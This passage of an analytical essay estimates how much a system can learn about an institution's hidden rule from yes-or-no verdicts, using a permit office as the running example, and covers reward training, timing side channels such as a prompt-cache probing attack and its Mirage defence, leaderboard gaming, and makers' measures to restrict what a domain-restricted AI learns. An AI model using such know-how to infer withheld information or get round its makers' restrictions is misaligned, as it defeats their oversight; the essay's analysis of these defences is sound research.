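| Time per reply | Example | Time for 20 replies in sequence |
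|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Permit office in the running example | 3.3 years |
| 10 business days | Upper limit in Los Angeles County's pilot | 9 months |
| 1 day | Pittsburg's goal for low-risk permits | 20 days |
| 1 minute | Assumed time for an instant check | 20 minutes |

An instant check also removes the need to choose between saving time and making fewer submissions, because an adaptive plan with many rounds would finish the same afternoon.

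The software may not apply the same rule as the office, though. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that one tool was 87% accurate in finding missing items and 92% accurate in judging whether a design complied. If the 8% of wrong judgements were random and equally likely in both directions, each judgement could provide at most 0.60 bits of information about the office's rule. Random errors would average out over repeated submissions, but a program that always gives the same answer to the same drawing will also repeat its mistakes. An applicant who questions it thousands of times will learn the program's rule accurately, but will need verdicts from the office's own reviewers to find where the two rules differ.

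Automated checks also cover only part of a review. Slides from a January 2026 workshop (LA County, 2026) listed plans that the service could not yet handle, including structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Officials quoted by MATR caution that the tools have trouble with complex zoning questions and that human review remains essential. A system could therefore learn the routine part of an office's rule in an afternoon but still need years to learn the part that people decide.

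### Rules that change

All of these calculations treat the rule as fixed. Backes and Köpf note that an attacker may get only as many measurements as the number of times a system reuses a key before replacing it. Amending an office's rule is like partly changing the key, because some of what the applicant has learned is no longer true.

Suppose the changes add r bits of new uncertainty each year. Over T years, the full history of the rule then contains H(R) + rT bits, where H(R) is the uncertainty at the start. If the replies can carry at most C bits a year, they provide no more than CT bits in that time. To know the rule correctly throughout, the applicant would need

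CT ≥ H(R) + rT,

which is impossible in the long run if C is less than r. A company that sends a drug regulator one application at a time, and gets only verdicts, could not keep up with standards that change by more than 1.2 bits a year.

Suppose each of the permit office's 20 requirements has a 5% chance per year of switching between being in force and not. These changes create 5.7 bits of new uncertainty a year. An applicant who files one design every 60 days gets at most 6.1 bits of information a year, barely more than the changes create. With a 10% clerical error rate, the limit falls to 3.2 bits a year, so the applicant cannot keep up with the changes.

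A simple plan may not be able to use the available capacity, even when that capacity is enough in theory. If verdicts are error-free and the applicant tests the requirements in rotation, each requirement is tested every 3.3 years. By then there is only about a 15% chance that the result has changed since the last test, so the verdict carries 0.6 bits instead of 1. The applicant's list will have about 1.5 outdated entries on average and will be completely correct about a fifth of the time. With one-day verdicts, the same rotation would take 20 days, and the list would contain an error only about 3% of the time.

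An applicant that stops testing will still notice a new requirement if its usual design doesn't meet it, but won't notice if the institution drops a requirement that the design already meets.

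## Why a few bits can be enough

The permit office's rule contains 20 bits only for an applicant who knows the list of possible requirements but has no idea which are in force. Anyone who starts with more knowledge has less to learn. Write K for everything a system knows about an institution before the first reply. The average uncertainty that the replies must remove is then

H(R|K) = H(R) − I(R;K),

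where H(R) is the uncertainty of someone without that knowledge. The table shows how much this changes the task, assuming that all the rules a system still considers possible are equally likely.

| What the system knows beforehand | Uncertainty left (bits) | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The building code, except for three doubtful clauses | 3 | 3 |
| The list of 20 possible requirements | 20 | 20 |
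| That exactly 10 of 1,000 features of a drawing matter | 78 | 78 to 100 |
| That any of the 1,000 features might matter | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows describe a system that doesn't have the list, so it has to consider every feature it can measure, from bolt spacing to paint thickness.

One applicant can learn almost nothing from a verdict that settles a question for another. Suppose a design fails ten of the 20 requirements. An applicant who knows only the list is almost sure that the office will reject it, and gains 0.01 bits on average from the verdict. An applicant who has read the code, knows that nine of those ten requirements are not in force, and gives even odds on the tenth gains a full bit. Reading the code can also reduce the gain. If a design fails only the tread requirement, the first applicant gains 1 bit from the verdict, while one who already knows the tread rule gains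 nothing. Having read the code doesn't raise the limit on how much an applicant can learn from a verdict, but it leaves fewer things to find out.

Knowledge lowers uncertainty on average, but a particular fact can raise it. In the earlier example where half of all offices copy a model code, an unfamiliar office's rule has an entropy of 11 bits. If an applicant learns that this office did not copy the code, the entropy rises to 20 bits.

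Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose the applicant who has read the code is 99% sure of each of the other 17 clauses, rather than certain. This adds only 1.4 bits of uncertainty, but after three verdicts on the doubtful clauses, the applicant still has a 16% chance of being wrong about at least one of the other 17. And if the applicant gives the true rule a probability of zero, no number of verdicts will change that.

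The makers of a domain-restricted system may underestimate what it can infer. They might remove every building code from its training data but keep drawings of real stairs, most of which some office once approved. From these drawings, the system could learn that treads are almost never shallower than a certain depth, even where mechanics would allow it. It would then start with a good guess about a requirement nobody had described to it.

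### Trading knowledge for verdicts

For the permit office, each bit of prior knowledge in the table's first two rows saves one verdict. A bit can save far more when an institution accepts only one exact answer, like the office that approves one design in a million. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that an applicant with k bits in doubt needs up to 2ᵏ − 1 verdicts to be sure of finding such an answer. With three bits in doubt, that is seven verdicts, and each well-chosen bit of outside information roughly halves the number.

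A badly chosen bit saves much less searching. A tip that reveals the whole design one time in 20, and nothing otherwise, is also worth 1 bit on average, but 19 times in 20 the applicant still has to do the full search.

An applicant also has to decide whether to do research before applying or only after a rejection. Suppose it is 98% sure that one formula is right and gives two others a 1% chance each. It can test one formula before it has to name the right one. If it tests the likely formula first, it needs to consult an expert only when the test fails, which happens 2% of the time. Doing all the research before the test would require at least one consultation every time.

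When verdicts contain errors, the order in which an applicant consults sources can affect accuracy too. Suppose a requirement has an even chance of being in force, the office's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the applicant can get only one verdict and hire only one consultant. One consultant can only confirm that the requirement is in force, and the other can only confirm that it is not. Each misses 10% of the cases it could confirm but never gives a false confirmation. An applicant who gets the verdict first can then hire the consultant who could contradict it, and will be wrong only 1% of the time. Choosing a consultant before seeing the verdict gives an error rate of at least 5%. A rejection can therefore help the applicant decide which source to consult next.

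These results describe an ideal reasoner. Yueksel also tested a small neural network on puzzles with hidden binary variables, with a fixed amount of training. The network used all the information it received when there were five hidden variables and none of it when there were 11.

### Success and failure in AI training

AI training tests how much can be learned from verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, and a program marks the result right or wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is therefore a verdict and has the same limit of 1 bit.

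In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reward training with pre-training, in which a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the true one. Each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict text well. In reward training, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit, and Ord puts the figure at over a million tokens for long software tasks. Reward training therefore provides a thousand to a million times less information for the same amount of computing.

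A yes-or-no result provides a full bit on average only when the success rate is 50%. If a language model gave the correct word a probability of one in 100,000, seeing that word would provide 16.6 bits, while learning only whether its own guess was right would provide about 0.0002 bits on average. Training a model from scratch on rewards is therefore like filing designs with ten faults, because almost every attempt fails and each failure provides little information. Reward training works much better on a model that already succeeds some of the time.

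Ord gives several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. A ceiling on information does not show how much a model learns, and graded scores could carry more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet consists of things like the exact wording of a hasty comment. Ord suspects that reward training produces deep skill in narrow areas but less of the breadth that comes from pre-training.

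*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why a few bits can be enough. When a model learns by copying a worked solution, nothing in the training signal marks which features of the text made the solution correct, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the method. When it learns from rewards, it makes several attempts at the same problem. Features that help are associated with success, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many attempts.

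Applicants can similarly learn from an approved drawing or from the verdict on a design that differs from it in one respect. The drawing contains thousands of details but does not show which of them the office cared about, whereas the verdict gives a single bit that shows whether the office's rule allows that difference.

### Training thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues tested how small a change to a model reward training needs. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, froze all of them and trained 13 new numbers. Each number scales a fixed random pattern of adjustments to the model's layers. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

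On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model's score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. When the model copied worked solutions instead, it reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes. A second experiment trained the model on harder problems, with these scores:

| Test | Untrained (%) | 13 numbers (%) | 196 numbers (%) | All parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
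| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Average of six tests | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters, and 196 numbers produced 87% of it.

A model is unlikely to learn mathematics from 208 bits. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Its starting scores on GSM8K fit this idea. Before this training, it scored 76% in one experiment and 88% in the other, where the baseline came from other researchers' measurements. Some of the rise from 76% may therefore reflect adjustment to the test's format.

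The effect also depends on the model. Llama models needed updates about ten times as large as Qwen models did to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which would leave unusually little to learn. Larger models generally needed smaller updates.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that small updates also work for programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Their compressed updates were on average 14,796 times smaller than the originals and kept 84–97% of the performance. But the researchers first trained a large update with rewards, then trained a smaller one using the resulting model's feedback on every token. The results are good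 evidence that a small update can hold a useful change, but not that rewards alone could have trained it.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that small updates generalise. Leaving out minor terms, if an update takes C bits and training used m problems, the score on new problems of the same kind is very unlikely to fall short of the training score by more than about

√(0.35 C/m).

For a 208-bit update and the 7,500 problems in the GSM8K training set, this is about 10 percentage points. Likewise, if an applicant's short rule of thumb fitted thousands of past decisions, it should work on new designs of the same kind. The guarantee would not extend to another city's office, or to spiral stairs if all the earlier designs had straight ones.

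A system could therefore adapt to an institution through a very small change, much smaller than its makers might look for, but the size of the change doesn't determine how quickly it could adapt. In the GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, so it received 90,000 verdicts. A permit office that answers one application every 60 days would take about 15,000 years to provide as many. A system that chose its designs well would need far fewer, but it would also have to start with some knowledge of permits. Qwen's earlier training had probably included a lot of mathematics, whereas a domain-restricted system's training may not have included any planning policies.

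### Rewards decided by a coin toss

A model can even improve when the verdicts contain no information about its answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained saved versions of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic problems. OLMo-2 is a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. In one condition the model received a reward for each correct answer, and in the other a coin toss decided every reward.

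| Version of the model | Average gain with correct rewards (points) | Average gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |

The early version learned almost nothing from correct rewards, while the late one learned a great deal despite starting at only 2.5%. A version's starting score poorly predicted how much it could learn. Two other versions both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

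A slightly later version had just begun mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text. Random rewards raised its score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, and four runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Because the rewards were random, they contained no information about which answers were right. Mao and colleagues propose that random rewards sometimes happen to strengthen useful habits the model already has. They acknowledge that the change may be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out.

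The effect was also erratic. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

Stronger versions might gain more because they produce better attempts. To test this, the researchers gave two versions the same attempts with the same random rewards. With the older version's attempts, the older version gained 0.6 points on average and the newer one gained 4.5. With the newer version's attempts, the older version gained 2.9 and the newer one gained 13.7. The difference must therefore lie partly in what each version had already learned.

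The wording of the task also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One run's score then rose from 20.5% to 68.5% under random rewards. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. An application form could have a similar effect on a system with some knowledge of buildings. A form with boxes for tread depth, fire rating and baluster gaps reveals many of the possible requirements before the office has judged anything.

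Choosing which run to keep can also pass on information, but Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of N finished runs passes on at most log₂ N bits about the correct answers. Choosing the best of eight adds at most 3 bits, but here it would mean keeping a model that scores 77.5% instead of one that might have stayed near 13.5%. As they note, a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The same limit applies to the 13-number experiment, where the researchers used the best of seven learning rates for each update size, which added at most 2.8 bits to the 208.

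The makers of a domain-restricted system could pass on an office's rule in this way without showing the system any verdicts. Suppose they run eight copies, each with a different combination of assumptions about the three doubtful clauses. If they keep the copy whose designs cost the least while always passing, they have selected the one with the right assumptions. That choice supplies all 3 bits that were in doubt. With a 20-bit rule, eight copies would cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the makers would need at least seven rounds of selection, with new variants each time.

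A system would learn nothing about the requirements from random verdicts, such as those of the office that draws lots, but it might still get better at drawing stairs. A rise in the approval rate at an ordinary office could therefore mean either that the system has learned the office's rule or that it has started using what it already knew about stairs.

### A falling apple

Long before these experiments, people disagreed about how much an ideal reasoner could infer from very little data. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes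 as titotal argues that this is wrong or at least misleading.

Pictures can distinguish between rival theories only if the theories predict different pictures, however many bits the pictures contain. If a theory's equations fit in a kilobyte, picking them out takes about 8,000 bits, while an uncompressed one-megapixel colour image contains 24 million.

titotal argues that they mostly don't. The first few frames rule out a huge number of possible worlds and may show that objects exist in three dimensions. After that the frames repeat one another, so the 21st adds little to the first 20. They show that the apple accelerates downwards, but not why. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass outside the picture. Two apples side by side would not help, because their attraction is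 billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze.

Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance and shield it from wind and vibration to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory. Observations that favour Einstein over Newton, such as the slight bending of starlight near the Sun, are even harder to make. titotal also set a trap for readers by using computer graphics for the article's pictures of an apple and of grass. The software that made them used neither theory of gravity.

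One commenter replied that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same fall, so the apple is not evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's either. A reasoner would then prefer whichever theory it considered simpler beforehand, and for a superintelligence that might be Einstein's. titotal found this hard to believe, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write. Both sides agreed that the frames could not separate the theories, so they were disagreeing about prior probabilities.

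More data of the same kind would not help. As with an office's silence, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. A more intelligent reasoner can form better hypotheses and calculate more accurately, but still cannot separate two theories that predict the same frames. titotal is therefore right that some conclusions require suitable observations. Yudkowsky is right that a few observations can decide between theories a reasoner has already thought of, provided the theories predict different things. The claim about general relativity also requires a prior that gives Einstein's theory a fair chance, and the three frames do not provide one.

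A system that submits applications has an advantage over someone watching a webcam because it can choose what to submit. It can test one requirement at a time, for example by submitting a stair design that violates only the tread-depth requirement. But it can vary only what appears in the application. An office may reject shallow treads because the code forbids them or because a supervisor dislikes them. If both explanations predict the same verdict on every possible drawing, the verdicts can't help the system tell which is correct. The system can still learn to draw deeper treads, but it will have to rely on prior knowledge to predict what the office will do when the supervisor retires.

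## Ways to make replies reveal less

An office could make its rule harder to learn by changing what it sends back. The makers of a domain-restricted system can get a similar effect by filtering each reply, so that the builder reads all of it but the system receives only part. Either way, losing information means more time, lower accuracy or worse later designs.

### Releasing replies on fixed dates

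When the clerks spend one day on each requirement in force, the delay on a fully compliant design reveals how many requirements there are, which is worth 3.2 bits. The office can remove some or all of this by holding finished replies until a set day after filing:

| When the office replies | Information in the delay (bits) | Average wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the reply is ready | 3.2 | 10 |
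| On the next fifth day | 1.2 | 12 |
| On day 10 or day 20 | 0.98 | 14 |
| On day 15, or day 20 if it needs longer | 0.05 | 15 |
| Always on day 20 | 0 | 20 |

The day-15 policy removes 98% of the information with half the extra wait of the day-20 policy. But in the rare cases when a reply under the day-15 policy comes on day 20, it shows that at least 16 requirements are in force, a surprise of 7.4 bits.

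An office may not know in advance how long its work will take. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way to handle this problem in computer systems, using a program that holds each output until a predicted time. As long as every output is ready by then, an observer learns only how many outputs there were. When one is late, the program switches to a slower schedule, and the observer learns that a prediction failed.

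In one version, the predicted time doubles after each missed prediction. Suppose the permit office promised a reply within one day and doubled the promised time, up to 32 days, whenever it missed the deadline. For compliant designs, the promise would settle at 8 or 16 days in over 99% of cases, and the average wait would settle at 14 days. The applicant would learn 0.87 bits on average from which promise held, and nothing more from later delays. If the backlog varied, the office would break more promises and reveal more.

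Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to services that answer several types of request, each with its own schedule. A permit office could likewise treat stairs and brackets separately. Each type may cause l failures before its failures start to slow down the others. For M requests of R types, none of which takes longer than T, the leak is at most

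log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1] bits.

The leak grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, whereas uncontrolled delays can leak in proportion to that number. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a web page that took 49 requests to load. With the requests grouped into seven types, the page took about 30% longer to load and leaked at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. With only two types, the loading time almost tripled.

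A limit of 850 bits protects a large confidential database, but it is over 40 times the size of the permit office's rule. Even for 20 submissions of one type and a 20-day maximum, the formula gives 24 bits, which is more than the rule contains. An office with a short secret would need a calculation for its own case, like the one that gave 0.87 bits.

Receipts can leak information, just as verdicts can. Moskowitz and Kang describe the *pump*, developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory for sending messages from a less secret computer system to a more secret one. The sender needs to know that each message arrived, but if the secret system sent its own receipts, a program there could send information back by varying their timing. The pump stores each message, sends the receipt after a random delay, and passes the message on separately. The delays depend on a moving average of the secret system's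 response times, so the pump slows communication only slightly when the two systems work at about the same pace.

Suppose the permit office sent receipts this way, with exponentially distributed delays based on the average processing time of its last 50 files. A file that took 20 days instead of 10 would raise that average by only 0.2 days, and the next receipt would reveal less than 0.0001 bits about whether the file had taken 10 or 20 days. The pump can't do the same for decisions, because the office can't send a decision before making it.

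A more recent design delays replies only when someone appears to be probing. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) is designed for language-model services that save their work on the beginning of a prompt so that later prompts with the same beginning get faster answers. An attacker can guess how another user's prompt continues, send the guess and see whether the answer starts early. Finding a long secret takes many guesses after the same beginning, so Mirage counts them. In its main setting, a user's first new continuation of a sensitive text gets an answer at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards triggers delays. From then on, almost every answer starts after the same wait, which is long enough for 97% of answers computed from scratch to have begun. The processor works on other requests during the wait.

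The median times before an answer started, for one 8-billion-parameter model, were:

| Defence | Ordinary first request (milliseconds) | Request during an attack (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 151 |
| Delay every sensitive request | 417 | 416 |
| Mirage | 150 | 418 |

Requests that involved no sensitive text took at most 1.5% longer than without a defence. On a larger model, Mirage cut the success rate of one attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. A classifier that saw 20 timings per guess could still tell saved answers from fresh ones slightly better than chance. From this, Yan and Zhang estimate a leak of at most 0.06 bits per probe. At that rate, extracting a 20-bit secret would take over 330 probes. A better classifier might find a larger leak.

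Mirage can spare ordinary users because they rarely try many continuations of the same text, but a builder improving a stair submits many variants of the same design. If the permit office answered each builder's first design promptly and held all later variants until day 20, only the delay on the first design would leak information, though honest builders would wait as long as anyone trying to learn the rule.

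### Merging categories of reply

Holding a letter until day 20 does not change its contents. If the office lists every broken requirement, its reply to a design that fails all 20 reveals the entire rule. If it instead groups the requirements under four headings of five and names only the headings where the design fell short, its reply to the same design reveals only 0.8 bits, because nearly every heading will have at least one requirement in force.

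The system can respond by filing designs that fail one requirement under each heading. Each reply then gives 4 bits:

| What a rejection names | Submissions needed to learn the rule | Time at 60 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Every broken requirement | 1 | 2 months |
| The headings concerned | 5 | 10 months |
| Nothing | 20 | 3.3 years |

A builder who is told only that a design failed on fire safety has to search through five requirements for the fault, or pay to meet all five. The office can't give the same reply for approval and rejection, because builders need to know whether they may build, so each submission can still reveal up to 1 bit.

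### Random error in verdicts

Wrong verdicts reduce that last bit, but they slow learning without preventing it:

| Verdicts that are wrong | Most information per verdict (bits) | Fewest submissions for a 20-bit rule | Wrong decisions per 1,000 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 72 | 200 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 169 | 300 |

Some of the wrong decisions would approve unsafe stairs. An office could avoid this by making only wrong rejections. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database that can use this approach. One user's update takes effect only if all 15 users' programs vote for it, so a spy among them can signal by voting yes or no. The system can obscure the signal by making the programs vote no at random. If each does so 10% of the time, the spy can send at most 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1 bit, but an honest update needs 4.9 attempts on average.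 At 20%, the spy can send at most 0.03 bits per attempt, and an honest update needs an average of 28 attempts.

### Caps on submissions

If the permit office allowed only ten test designs, the system would learn ten of the 20 bits and have one chance in 1,024 of guessing the rest. A limit of five designs a year would make the full plan take four years. It would also stop a builder with 50 ordinary stairs from building most of them.

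Capping rejections would be easier on ordinary builders. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes such a limit for analysts who ask yes-or-no questions about hidden data. Its method, SparseValidate, stops answering after a set number of failures. If the permit office stopped after a third rejection, an applicant filing up to 100 designs would receive one of 166,751 possible sequences of verdicts, which could carry at most 17.3 bits instead of 100. A system working through the 20 test designs would reach its third rejection after six verdicts on average. A builder whose designs pass 99% of the time would have an 8% chance of reaching it within 100 designs.

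Either cap fails if the office counts each copy of a system separately, because copies that share a log can divide the test designs among themselves. Mirage avoids a similar problem by putting all anonymous users under a single count, but one attacker could then slow down the rest.

### Clearing memory between tasks

Makers who can't change an office's replies can erase the system's records after each project. If a project involves three submissions and the office returns only verdicts, the system holds at most 3 bits from those replies, and it starts the next project with all 20 bits of uncertainty.

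Erasure also removes the reason to experiment. Suppose again that a fire rating adds $100 to each stair, a rejection costs $5,000, and the rating has an even chance of being required. A builder with 200 stairs to file gains $7,500 on average by leaving the rating off the first one and remembering the answer. A system whose memory is erased after every stair would risk $5,000 to save $100, so it includes the rating each time and never learns whether the office requires it.

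The makers would have to erase approved templates and undo any retraining on past verdicts too.

### Hidden test sets in machine-learning contests

Machine-learning contests have used several of these measures with entrants who have strong reasons to learn from their scores. On Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform, entrants submit predictions for a set of examples whose correct labels they can't see. A public leaderboard scores each entry on some of these examples, and the rest determine the final ranking. Entrants who tune their predictions to the public scores may *overfit*, meaning their scores rise on those examples but not on new ones. Kaggle limits how often entrants may resubmit and, to some extent, how precise the scores are.

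*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant could exploit the scores without knowing anything about the task. The entrant submits random guesses for yes-or-no labels, keeps the entries that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. With 4,000 public labels, 400 random entries would raise the public score to about 57%, while accuracy on other examples would stay at 50%.

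Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each new entry's error rate on the hidden labels with the entrant's best published figure. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the software publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so the entrant can't tell a slightly better entry from a much worse one.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the published figure can improve only about 20 times. Everything the entrant has seen can be summarized in a list of the entries that brought an improvement and the new figure each time. Blum and Hardt's formula limits this list to 358 bits for 1,000 entries. Ordinary scores for 1,000 random entries could carry up to about 7,000 bits, more than the 4,000 bits in the labels. A permit office that scored designs out of 100 could use the same rule and announce a score only when it beat the applicant's previous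 best by at least 5 points.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin from the statistical uncertainty in each comparison. In a simulated attack, ordinary scores quickly became inflated, while this version's scores had only a small bias. When they applied it to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the top ten barely changed. Because that contest had seen little overfitting, the test shows that the Ladder did little harm there but doesn't show that it was needed.

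Entrants with several accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) guarantees a given accuracy if the number of hidden examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which works however many accounts an entrant has.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* lets analysts check findings from their own training data against a hidden set. For each finding, the software compares an average, such as a model's accuracy, on the two sets. If the difference is below a threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden figure with noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out, so an analyst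 whose findings hold up can ask a great many questions.

Researchers tested the reusable holdout on random data with 10,000 examples in each set, where no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets. The resulting model scored over 63% on an ordinary hidden set, but the reusable holdout prevented this overfitting. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it. A permit office could use a similar check to let applicants test their forecasts against hidden past decisions.

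Real entrants seem to have overfitted much less than these attacks allow. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, some with tens of thousands of entries. They looked most closely at 34 contests scored on simple accuracy. In most of these, the two scores differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the final score was about as likely to be higher as lower. Five contests had larger gaps, but one had not divided its examples randomly and the others had very little test data. The top 10% of entries showed some signs of overfitting, typically worth less than a percentage point.

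They question whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. The contests can't settle this, because Kaggle already limited resubmissions. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. People who use a score only to check whether an entry clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder.

Automated entrants may behave differently. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn studied Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new model configuration based on the scores of earlier ones. They ran it 100 times on each of 64 datasets, trying 250 configurations per run. Later configurations were significantly more overfitted than earlier ones on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, but on only three of the 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number. On the datasets with two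 classes, the finally chosen configuration scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the validation data than on new data, though part of that gap comes from picking the best of many scores.

The validation sets in these tests had at most about 500 examples, far fewer than in the largest Kaggle contests. But in further tests with 5,000 examples, the optimiser's choices on one dataset were still 3.3 times as overfitted as those of a random search. They also performed better than the random search's choices on new data, so only part of what the optimiser gained from the scores was specific to the validation examples.

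An applicant who learns an office's rule is more like a Kaggle entrant who makes general progress than one who overfits, because the rule will also apply to the next stair. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about hidden test labels, but they are little help in estimating how much an applicant could learn about an institution. Even a measure that completely prevented overfitting could let the applicant learn the whole rule.

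### The cost of withholding feedback

If a rejection lists every fault, a builder whose first design fails every requirement needs two submissions. If the office replies only "approved" or "rejected", the builder needs 20 submissions to find out exactly what it requires, so the office has ten times as many files to read. The builder can avoid this by meeting every possible requirement, but then pays for features the office doesn't require.

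The Seq@K experiments showed that language models also meet far fewer hidden requirements when they aren't given informed reasons. The US Congress evidently thought vague answers about generic drugs were too harmful, since it required the FDA to name the ingredients that differ.

Honest applicants also have a claim to be told the reasons for a decision, whether or not giving them is efficient. Someone who doesn't know why an office refused a design can't show that the office misread the drawing, and has little basis for an appeal. Random errors added on purpose make this worse, because an applicant can't tell them from correct decisions.

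A filter on the system's side avoids this unfairness, since the builder still gets the full letter. But it protects less than it seems to, because if the builder deepens the treads by hand and returns the drawing to the system for further work, the system can infer most of the reason from the change.

Another answer is to give full technical reasons and remove only what reveals the people who decide. Write R for the technical rule, E for the person handling the file and T for the text of the reply. The information in the text splits into

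I(R,E;T|x) = I(R;T|x) + I(E;T|x,R).

The first term helps the designer. The second term is how much the text reveals about the person once the rule is known, so it is zero if every clerk would write "tread 220 mm, minimum 250 mm" about the same drawing.

A full list of reasons can reveal less about the clerk than a partial one. Suppose two clerks are equally likely to handle a design with a fire fault and a handrail fault, and each names only one fault. If one clerk picks the fire fault 70% of the time and the other 30%, the choice reveals 0.12 bits about who handled the file. If both clerks instead list both faults in a fixed order, the list reveals nothing about which of them handled it.

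The weakness of this answer is that a system that knows the technical rule can more easily notice when a decision departs from it. If a design meets every published requirement and is still rejected, the system can check whether such rejections depend on who handled the application. Without the rule, it might have attributed the rejection to a feature of the design, such as the handrail. Some technical reasons, such as a limit on paint colours, also describe people's preferences directly.

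Researchers could test the case for standard technical reasons by simulating an office with several clerks and setting each clerk's habits. They would give copies of one system bare verdicts, standard technical reasons or free-form letters, then measure how good each copy's designs became and how well it could predict different clerks' decisions on new designs of equal technical quality. The case would be strong if technical reasons improved the designs about as much as letters did, but made the clerks no more predictable than bare verdicts did. If technical reasons also made the copies better at telling the clerks apart, the system's makers would have to choose between better designs and a system that has learned less about people.
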